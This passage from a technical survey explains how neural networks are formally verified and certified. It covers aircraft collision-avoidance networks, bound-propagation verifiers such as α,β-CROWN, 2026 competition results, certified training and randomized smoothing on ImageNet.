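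Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a single network. In flight, the system issues an advisory every second, the aircraft turns, and the turn changes the inputs for the next run. Whether two aircraft collide in this closed loop depends on the whole sequence of advisories and turns.

Property 3 shows how little a proof about one decision can guarantee about the outcome. It covers two aircraft flying almost straight at each other, at most 1,800 feet apart, with a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. If they are at the same altitude, they will be within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. A turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft only a few feet sideways in that time. The proof guarantees that the network will order a turn, in either direction, but by then no turn can keep the aircraft 500 feet apart.

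*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses complete encounters, using the same family of 45 networks that Katz and colleagues had studied. The two papers give different values for one of the nine altitude times (40 seconds in one and 50 in the other), but this matters only when the aircraft start at different altitudes. At equal altitude, the system uses only five of the networks, and Properties 1, 3 and 4 hold for all five.

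Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They counted any approach within 500 feet at the same altitude as a collision, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision. The method has four steps:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets by position, heading, speed, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
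2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the system had just issued a given advisory.
3. Round those earlier positions, headings and speeds to a grid, run the network once for each grid cell, and keep only the cells where it really outputs that advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining cells. If none are left, that collision cannot happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision.

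The rounding in step 3 replaces reasoning about the network's weights with a finite number of ordinary runs. It therefore works for a network of any size or type, but only if there are few enough inputs to keep the grid manageable. The system searched is also slightly different from the original, because its network always receives rounded inputs. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each collision on the original system without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again.

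They made assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A collision under these conditions is therefore caused by the advisories themselves, and a real system would face much harder ones.

### The collisions

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Four of them also occur in the original system without rounding:

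| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | Course of the encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The system turns the aircraft into the path of an intruder coming from behind |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft start at different altitudes, and a long right turn brings them together as they reach the same one |
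| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advisory switches from a left turn to a strong right turn just before the collision |

The second case is the most troubling, because the system causes the collision. Based on the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the aircraft would have passed about 4,260 feet apart if neither had turned. Instead, the system ordered a right turn seven seconds into the encounter and continued it until the aircraft were 254 feet apart.

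In the fourth case, the likely cause is the way the system represents direction. The angle to the intruder runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so the input jumps from one end of the scale to the other when an intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. The advisory changed sides at the moment of this jump.

None of this contradicts the proofs by Katz and colleagues. Properties 1 to 4, the ones they checked across the family, apply only when one's own aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more. It was slower in all four collisions, so the proofs did not cover these encounters. More properties of the same kind would have improved coverage, but each would still have described a single decision. A turn that is reasonable on its own can still lead to a position from which the next advisories cannot prevent a collision.

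Bak and Tran also looked for collisions by simulation. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number developers had originally simulated to test the collision avoidance system, with starting conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range. At equal altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The simulations also missed more extreme cases. In 150 million encounters at equal altitude, no collision occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882.

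Developers usually judge a collision avoidance system by whether it reduces the total number of collisions in simulation. A system can reduce the total and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for one range of speeds. When they kept the own aircraft's speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the search checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and ruled out every collision. This proof holds only for the system with rounded inputs. When they tried a lower range, 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found the third collision in the table.

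### Per-decision properties that do add up

A proof about single decisions can guarantee a safe encounter if the property is chosen with the physics in mind. For example, suppose a car is closing on the car ahead at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop closing. Proving that its controller always brakes fully when the gap is less than 50 metres would not guarantee safety, because a car that waits until 50 metres to brake will hit the car ahead at a relative speed of 20 metres per second.

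A better rule is that the gap must always be longer than the distance needed to brake. If the controller makes one decision per second, it may keep its speed only if the gap will still be long enough a second later, and otherwise it must brake. At 30 metres per second, keeping its speed requires a gap of more than 120 metres. If the rule holds now and every decision respects it, it also holds after the next decision, and so on for the rest of the drive. A condition that each step preserves is called an *invariant*.

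*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turned this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each situation. Someone must already have proved, from the equations of motion, that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe. VerSAILLE then derives a question about a single run of the network, namely whether any input that satisfies the invariant makes the network choose a forbidden action. If no such input exists, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network, without any time limit.

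These questions usually involve squares and products, because braking distances and flight paths do, but most verifiers accept only linear constraints. A second tool, Mosaic, divides the input set into regions, replaces the curved boundaries with straight ones that leave a margin, and passes each region to an ordinary verifier. The margin can produce false alarms, so Mosaic checks each alarm against the exact curved constraint. This check is manageable because the network is a single linear formula on each piece of the input space. Mosaic is sound and complete for networks made up of linear pieces.

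Teuber and colleagues applied both tools to VCAS, a simplified open-source system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending. They took the control envelope from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues. VCAS has one network for each previous advisory, each with 270 ReLU units, and these are not the networks that Bak and Tran studied. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of them, leaving out the one for "clear of conflict".

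Of the eight networks, the two that apply after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six are unsafe. Mosaic took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network to list every region of inputs that leads to a forbidden advisory, and found between 5,259 and 49,428 in each. Engineers can use such a list to retrain the network or to decide when a backup controller should take over. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advised a descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

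The guarantee has no time limit, but it does depend on several assumptions:

- The intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues looked at intruders that climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.
- The encounter starts inside the invariant, between 6 and 40 seconds before the potential collision, and within set limits on relative height and vertical speed.
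- The check ignores "clear of conflict" advisories, as Jeannin and colleagues had done. A network that never raised an alarm would therefore pass.

Two safe networks also don't guarantee a safe system, because the system switches networks with each new advisory. An encounter that begins with one of the two can continue with one of the other six.

Some benchmarks in the 2026 competition take a similar approach. In one called cersyve, the designers combined a controller, the equations of motion and a proposed safe region into a single network for each of nine control tasks. Verifiers then check whether the region is free of forbidden states and whether the system always stays inside it. Three tools settled all 12 questions, and the safety property held in half of them. The tasks are small, with only two to six state variables. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a small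 drone, and two tools settled all 80 of its questions. That benchmark uses a trained network in place of the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to an approximation of the drone.

### Building the system to fit the proof

Teuber and colleagues object that an analysis with rounded inputs applies to a substitute for the real system. This is a fair criticism of Bak and Tran's safety proof, but not of the collisions they found, which they confirmed on the original system. Bak and Tran themselves suggest one answer, which is for the aircraft's system to round the inputs before they reach the network. The network would then behave like a large lookup table, though its advice would be slightly worse.

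Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, go further with a design called a Safety Net. They train a network to imitate the original table, run it on every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a small correction table. In flight, the system checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combination matches the original table on every entry, however inaccurate the network is, because a less accurate network is paired with a larger correction table. In their best designs, the network was right on at least 97% of entries, and the complete system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal avoidance and more than ten times smaller for vertical avoidance.

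This guarantee needs no verifier, but it covers only the points on the grid. Other researchers had used verifiers on an earlier version of the design to cover the space between the points as well. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and proved agreement box by box, but only for aircraft at the same altitude and at one fixed speed each. The horizontal system in the 2026 work also fixes both speeds, at 200 feet per second, so it excludes the large speed differences behind most of the collisions that Bak and Tran found. Christensen and colleagues note that the tables for the full ACAS X specification are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones they compressed.

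They describe the output as 100% correct, meaning that it agrees with the table. The table itself may not prevent collisions, and a Safety Net built from a flawed table would reproduce its flaws exactly. According to Teuber and colleagues, Jeannin and colleagues showed that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe.

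## Image classifiers under small pixel changes, and how far proofs scale

The aircraft networks have only a few inputs, so a verifier can make progress by dividing up the input ranges. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, so progress on them has to come from tighter bounds.

The usual specification is local robustness within ε per pixel. Take a test image x₀ whose colour values run from 0 to 1. The input set contains every image x that satisfies

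|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

Researchers call this set a ball, although it is a box with one dimension per colour value. They usually write ε as a fraction of 255, the number of steps in an ordinary colour scale. With ε = 2/255, each value can move up or down by up to two steps, independently of the others, and a person would not notice.

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. If the right class is c, the property is that the margin f_c(x) − f_j(x) stays above zero for every other class j. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs, has ten classes, so each image has nine margins. A verifier computes a lower bound on each margin over the whole ball, and if all nine bounds are positive, it has proved local robustness for that image.

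### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps many of the relationships between units that interval arithmetic discards. It bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Suppose the sum s entering a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin set it out, the relaxation is

λs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l),

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1.

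For a unit with l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(s + 1). It is exact at both ends of the range, but at s = 0 it allows an output of 0.75 when the true output is 0. The error of the lower line depends on its slope λ. With λ = 1, the line is exact for positive sums and too low by up to 1 for negative ones, while with λ = 0 it is exact for negative sums and too low by up to 3 for positive ones. Units whose state is already decided need no relaxation.

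CROWN starts from the output and works back towards the input. At each layer it replaces every undecided ReLU with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line where the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the image, A·x + b, and its smallest value over the ball is

A·x₀ + b − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

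CROWN also needs l and u for every undecided unit, and it can get them by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers.

CROWN gives a tighter bound for the earlier example y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), where interval arithmetic gave only y ≤ 4. The sum s = x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so CROWN bounds the first unit above by 0.5s + 1 and the second by −0.5s + 1. Adding these bounds cancels s and gives y ≤ 2, which is the true maximum.

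The lower bound on y is (λ₁ − λ₂)s. If λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, the bound is −2, but if the two slopes are equal, it is 0, which is exact. A refinement called α-CROWN starts with some choice of slopes and improves them by gradient ascent, the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains a network. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound is sound whenever the verifier stops adjusting.

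### The convex relaxation barrier

Some true properties remain out of reach however well the verifier chooses its slopes. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a small network that shows why:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1.

The first unit never receives a negative sum, so only the second is undecided. The true maximum of y is 2, because y equals 2x₁ when x₁ is the larger input and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. The upper line for the second unit is 0.5(x₁ − x₂ + 1), which gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this bound is 2.5, because the second unit outputs 0 there but its upper line allows 0.5. A verifier that relies on this line cannot prove the true claim that y ≤ 2.2.

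No better line exists. If h is the unit's output, the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l) describe a triangle, the smallest convex shape containing the graph of the ReLU between l and u. (A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) A method that replaces each ReLU separately with a convex shape therefore cannot do better than the triangle. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019.

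One way past the barrier is to add a *cutting plane*, an extra inequality that uses more than the unit's own sum. In this example, h is at most 1 − x₂ because neither input exceeds 1. Adding this inequality gives y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₂) = x₁ + 1, so y is at most 2. The triangle misses this inequality because the triangle depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂, not on each input separately.

The other way is to split on the state of the undecided unit. If it is active, y = 2x₁, and if it is inactive, y = x₁ + x₂, so y is at most 2 in either case.

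### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* turns such splits into a systematic search. The verifier computes bounds for the whole ball and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits on an undecided unit and bounds the two subproblems separately. It discards the subproblems it proves and keeps splitting the rest until none remain, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time.

A method called β-CROWN builds each subproblem's assumption into the bounds. In the first network above, suppose a subproblem assumes s ≥ 0. Then y = s, but a bound that ignores the assumption still allows s to be −2. β-CROWN subtracts βs from the lower bound, where β ≥ 0. Since s is not negative, y ≥ s − βs, and β = 1 gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0. The verifier finds good values of β by gradient steps, as it does for the slopes.

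According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, this removes the need to solve a linear program for every subproblem. The work becomes matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly, so a verifier can bound thousands of subproblems at once.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these methods. It also generates cutting planes from combinations of unit states it has already ruled out. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes a newer component, Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of subproblems that need no further checking. Clip-and-Verify cut the running time by more than half on some control problems. α,β-CROWN has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021.

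### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries (94%) in the regular track of the 2026 competition. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

Another entry, SuperSimple, roughly indicates how much branching matters. It searches for a counterexample with an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without branching if they fail. It settled 1,551 queries but proved only 544 properties. Part of the gap is due to SuperSimple running without a GPU.

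The 94% figure is a poor guide to how well verification works on image classifiers. Almost a third of the queries come from safeNLP, a benchmark of tiny networks that classify sentences after a language model has turned each sentence into a list of numbers. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of them. About 200 of the 209 queries it left unsettled concern image classifiers. Its results on a selection of the benchmarks were:

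| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
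| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| cGAN (generated images) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all but one of the queries about them. It left 77 of 200 queries open for the vision transformers, which have about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest cGAN networks.

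Transformers are hard to verify partly because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and a ReLU relaxation does not cover such products. The benchmark's designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, deliberately kept its two networks small. One has two layers and the other has three. Both classify about 60% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly and are tested against pixel changes of only 1/255. By comparison, ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has about 86 million parameters.

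The designers also chose which images to include. For the vision transformers, they removed images that an attack could break and images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that plain CROWN could verify but kept some with known counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the queries. They filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way. This helps the benchmarks separate good verifiers from mediocre ones, but the share of queries settled does not estimate the share of ordinary images a verifier could handle. The filtering also left the vision transformer benchmark with almost no false properties that could expose a wrong verdict, so it provides little check on a verifier like ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 queries in about a second each.

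The traffic sign networks show that a classifier can have high accuracy and very poor robustness. Their weights are nearly all +1 or −1, so they take little compute to run, and the best one recognises 96% of German traffic signs in ordinary testing. The queries allow changes of 1 to 15 colour levels. No tool proved any of the 45 queries, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

### What the VGG-16 proofs cover

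VGG-16, a well-known image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the table. Its input images have 150,528 colour values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, which range from changing one of these values to changing all of them. When only one value changes, few units are undecided and most of the calculation resembles an ordinary run of the network.

α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds on 15 of the queries and between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds on the other three, close to the average time limit of 1,200 seconds. Vibecheck proved one of those three, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT, the only other tools with any results on this benchmark, proved none of them. The slow queries may be the ones that change many values, but Ladner and colleagues do not list how many values each query changes.

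These proofs cover a network with 138 million parameters, which would have been far too large for Reluplex. But 18 queries about randomly chosen pixels are too few to show that verifiers can routinely certify networks of this size against changes to the whole image.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

A network is much easier to verify if its designers prepare for verification during training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, on each training image. *Certified training* instead reduces an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball around the image, usually computed with interval arithmetic. This tends to produce weights that give tight interval bounds and units that stay in one state throughout the ball, which leaves fewer units to split.

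Training on interval bounds alone restricts the network severely and lowers its accuracy, so newer methods compromise. One of these, MTL-IBP, trains on a weighted mix of the interval bound and the loss at a bad point that an attack has found. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used it to train six networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, the standard type for images, and the wide version has more units per layer. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves local robustness.

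| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

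Networks with ordinary training exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A CNN-7 network trained for provable robustness to pixel changes of up to 2/255 misclassifies about one in six unchanged images. When trained for changes of up to 8/255, which are still small, it misclassifies more than two in five.

The wide network at 2/255 is more accurate than the ordinary CNN-7, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. It could well be the more robust of the two, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on some images, and these may or may not have counterexamples. The robust share could therefore be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide network and from 66.0% to 72.6% for the ordinary one. For each network, about another 11% of images are classified correctly but have counterexamples.

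Verification time is becoming an obstacle to better certified training. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, and these alone used almost 35 days of computing. Kaulen turned 60 of the queries into a competition benchmark, favoring hard ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

Certified training also produces a different network, so a company cannot use it to prove anything about an accurate classifier it already has. The method can only provide a replacement that is easier to verify and usually less accurate.

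### The memory limit

GPU memory also limits the size of the networks that a verifier can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to overcome this limit by dividing the verifier's work between two GPUs, with techniques that developers normally use to train large models.

In *tensor parallelism*, each GPU holds half of every weight matrix and half of the coefficients that CROWN carries back through the network. On a network with 4,096 inputs and a hidden layer of 262,144 units, this cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. For deeper networks, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. The resulting bounds were sound but much looser than those from a single GPU. The difference was up to 6 in networks labelled 256×4 and almost 800 in one labelled 256×6, which makes the bounds too loose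 to prove that a margin is positive.

The other technique, *fully sharded data parallelism*, divides only the storage of the weights. Each GPU keeps half of them and assembles a complete layer when it needs one. The technique gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

Once the verifier began branch and bound, dividing the weights between two GPUs no longer saved memory. For one small digit classifier, it slightly increased the memory each GPU needed. The classifier's weights took up only 1.5 megabytes, but α-CROWN's slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, because the verifier stores separate slopes for each subproblem and was working on up to 4,096 at a time. For a larger CIFAR-100 network, the weights took up 95 megabytes and the slopes more than 4 gigabytes.

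VGG-16, a larger network, has about 13.6 million ReLU units. If all of them were undecided, storing one four-byte slope per unit for 4,096 subproblems would take about 220 gigabytes, whereas the GPUs in the competition have at most 24. A verifier can work on fewer subproblems at a time, but then it loses much of the speed that makes branch and bound practical. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs. This would raise the limit, but the number of subproblems can still grow exponentially. Certificates based on random sampling can reach larger classifiers, but they hold only with high probability.

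### What a ball around a test image leaves out

A certified accuracy of 66% at 2/255 means that the verifier has proofs for 6,604 balls. A new photograph will almost never lie inside one of them. If the new photographs come from the same source as the test images, we can reasonably expect a verifier to certify about 66% of them too, but this is a statistical estimate, not a proof. One could also run the verifier on each new image, but this could take many minutes and would show only that the label is stable, not that it is right, because nobody has checked the new image.

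Many changes that seem minor to a person also fall outside the ball. Brightening an image by 10% changes its lightest values by about 25 levels, but a ball with ε = 2/255 allows a change of only two. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by more than 200 levels. A small rotation has a similar effect, and fog changes almost every value by a large amount.

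To cover one of these changes, the input set has to describe that particular change, which some of the competition's benchmarks try to do. Raising ε until the ball includes the change would not work, because a ball with ε = 128/255 around any image contains the same plain grey picture, and no classifier can give that picture the right label for every original.

MetaRoom tests whether small camera movements affect the recognition of indoor objects. It projects a detailed three-dimensional model of a room from slightly different camera positions and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The camera's position changes along only one dimension, but the method lets each pixel vary independently within its range, which creates a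 box with 5,376 dimensions. Most of the images in this box could not come from any camera position. A counterexample may therefore never occur in reality, although a proof covers every real image in the range.

Another benchmark covers shear, which slants a picture sideways. It uses a generative network, trained to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, whose output feeds into a classifier. The verifier then checks a range of settings for the generative network. Six tools settled all 72 queries, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. These proofs cover only images the generative network can produce, so if it draws slanted digits badly, they may not apply to real ones. Using the same approach for fog would require a generative network that can produce every relevant foggy image, and a proof about the classifier could not show that the network does so.

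### Global robustness

A more ambitious aim is to prove robustness for every possible input, rather than for a list of test images. Athavale and colleagues explain why no useful classifier can satisfy the obvious definition, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same label. If a network labels some images "cat" and others "dog", inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between the two labels can be arbitrarily close together.

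Their solution uses the network's confidence. A standard formula called softmax converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence. An earlier definition required every input within ε of a confidently classified input to receive the same label. Athavale and colleagues propose a weaker, symmetric version, in which two inputs within ε of each other must have the same label only if the network is confident about both.

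A classifier with one input, x, shows the difference. It gives the first class a score of x and the second a score of 0, so it picks the first class when x is positive and the second when x is negative. Its confidence reaches 75% when x is at least 1.1 away from zero. Confident inputs with different labels are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric property holds for ε = 1.5. The earlier property fails because the network puts x = 1.1 in the first class with 75% confidence but puts x = −0.4, which is 1.5 away, in the second with 60% confidence. Athavale and colleagues argue that this failure is acceptable if people review low-confidence answers or the system rejects them.

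Global robustness is much harder to verify because it concerns two runs of the network on different inputs, each of which can lie anywhere in the input space. Over such a large set, far more units are undecided. Bounding each run separately and then subtracting the bounds also loses too much information. If two inputs to a ReLU both lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1, their outputs also differ by at most 0.1, but subtracting the separate output ranges only shows that they differ by at most 1.

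TwoSafe, Athavale and colleagues' tool, therefore tracks the difference between the two runs alongside the runs themselves. Its test cases include a network that classifies particles at CERN and another that recognises a wearer's activity from sensor data. The best earlier verifier for this kind of global robustness could handle about 15 ReLU units. TwoSafe can handle a network with a layer of 500 units, or one with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. VGG-16 still has more than 10,000 times as many units as either network.

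A global proof would cover new images, including foggy ones, but it would guarantee only that confident answers are stable under small changes, so a network that was never confident would pass.

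## Random smoothing of ImageNet classifiers, which trades certainty for size

*Randomized smoothing* only has to run the classifier, so it avoids the memory and time limits of verifiers like α,β-CROWN and works for a network of any size or design. But its guarantee covers a modified classifier rather than the original, and holds only with high probability.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph has 150,528 colour values at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels. No other certification method had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time.

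### How smoothing works

The starting point is any classifier f, which Cohen and colleagues call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often chooses for noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c has the highest probability.

The noise is Gaussian, meaning each colour value changes by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 makes a photograph extremely grainy. Ordinary classifiers do badly on such pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images.

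Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network, so the certification program estimates them:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common answer, A, as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of A, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above ½, report A and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

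Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The certificate guarantees that g returns A for every image within a Euclidean distance R of x, where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values.

Suppose f returns A for all 100,000 copies. If the true probability of A were p, this would happen with probability p^100,000, which equals 0.001 when p = 0.99993. R is therefore about 3.81σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. No larger radius can be certified with this sample size and confidence, even if f always returns A. If f returns a different answer for 1% of the copies, R falls to about 2.29σ.

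### Why the radius is valid

Suppose an attacker changes x by δ, which has length r. The noisy copies move by δ too, and the probability of A may fall. The certificate has to hold for the worst base classifier that returns A with probability p around the original image.

In that worst case, the classifier returns A on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other side, farther in the direction of δ. If it returns A with probability p on the original cloud, it returns other answers on the remaining 1 − p. Those answers reduce A's probability on the moved cloud most where that cloud is densest relative to the original. With Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction.

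This boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attacker's move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r away, so the probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The probability of A is guaranteed to stay above ½ as long as the length of the change, r, is less than the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). If p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, R is 0.64. A change of length 0.4 can then lower the probability of A from 90% to 68% at worst, so A remains the majority answer.

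The proof assumes nothing about f, so the certification program doesn't need access to f's weights. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p and σ alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond R.

Agarwal's information barrier does not prevent this, because smoothing makes a narrow spike in f's output harmless. For a one-dimensional input and σ = 0.5, a spike 0.001 wide affects at most 0.08% of the noisy copies. The spike remains in f, so the certificate does not protect anyone who uses f without the noise.

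### High confidence and certainty

Unlike a sound verifier's proof, a smoothing certificate depends on random sampling. It can be wrong if the 100,000 noisy copies happen to be unrepresentative, but the method limits the chance of this to 0.1% per image. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so the expected number of wrong certificates was at most 0.5.

The 0.1% chance of error comes from the noise the program draws, not from the images an attacker might choose. If the estimate of p is correct, the guarantee covers every image within the radius. Testing 100,000 random neighbours of an image, by contrast, would not rule out rare counterexamples.

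Raising the confidence reduces the radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies agree, cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a trillion reduces the radius from 3.81σ to 3.45σ. Raising the radius requires many more copies. At 99.9% confidence, a radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies and 5σ takes about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image for 100,000 copies on a 2019 graphics card, so 5σ would have taken more than seven hours per image.

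The certificate applies to g, which nobody can run exactly because that would take infinitely many noisy copies of each picture. A working system instead samples new copies for every prediction. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this by finding a change just inside the certified radius that leaves A barely ahead. The program may then abstain often, though it will rarely return a wrong class.

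### From Euclidean distance to a change per pixel

Verifiers usually limit the change to each colour value separately, whereas smoothing limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing all d values by ε gives a length of ε√d, so a certified radius R covers a change to every value of up to R/√d. For ImageNet, √d is about 388, so the best possible radius at σ = 0.5, about 1.9, covers a change of about 1.25/255 to every value.

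The table shows the 2019 ImageNet results converted in the same way. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged images that the smoothed classifier gets right.

| Certified radius | σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Guaranteed change to every colour value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3/255 |
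| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0/255 |

A radius of 0.5 covers a change of one step of 1/255 to any 16,256 values in the image, or of 127 steps to any one value, but not a change of one step to every value. Smoothing is therefore better suited to large changes in a few values than to small changes in all of them.

Certifying a change of 8/255, a common target in research, would require a radius of about 12.2. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 copies the same label, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

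### Limits on every kind of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give equally good guarantees for other sets of changes. Three papers from 2020 show, each under somewhat different conditions, that no noise can avoid the factor √d for per-pixel changes.

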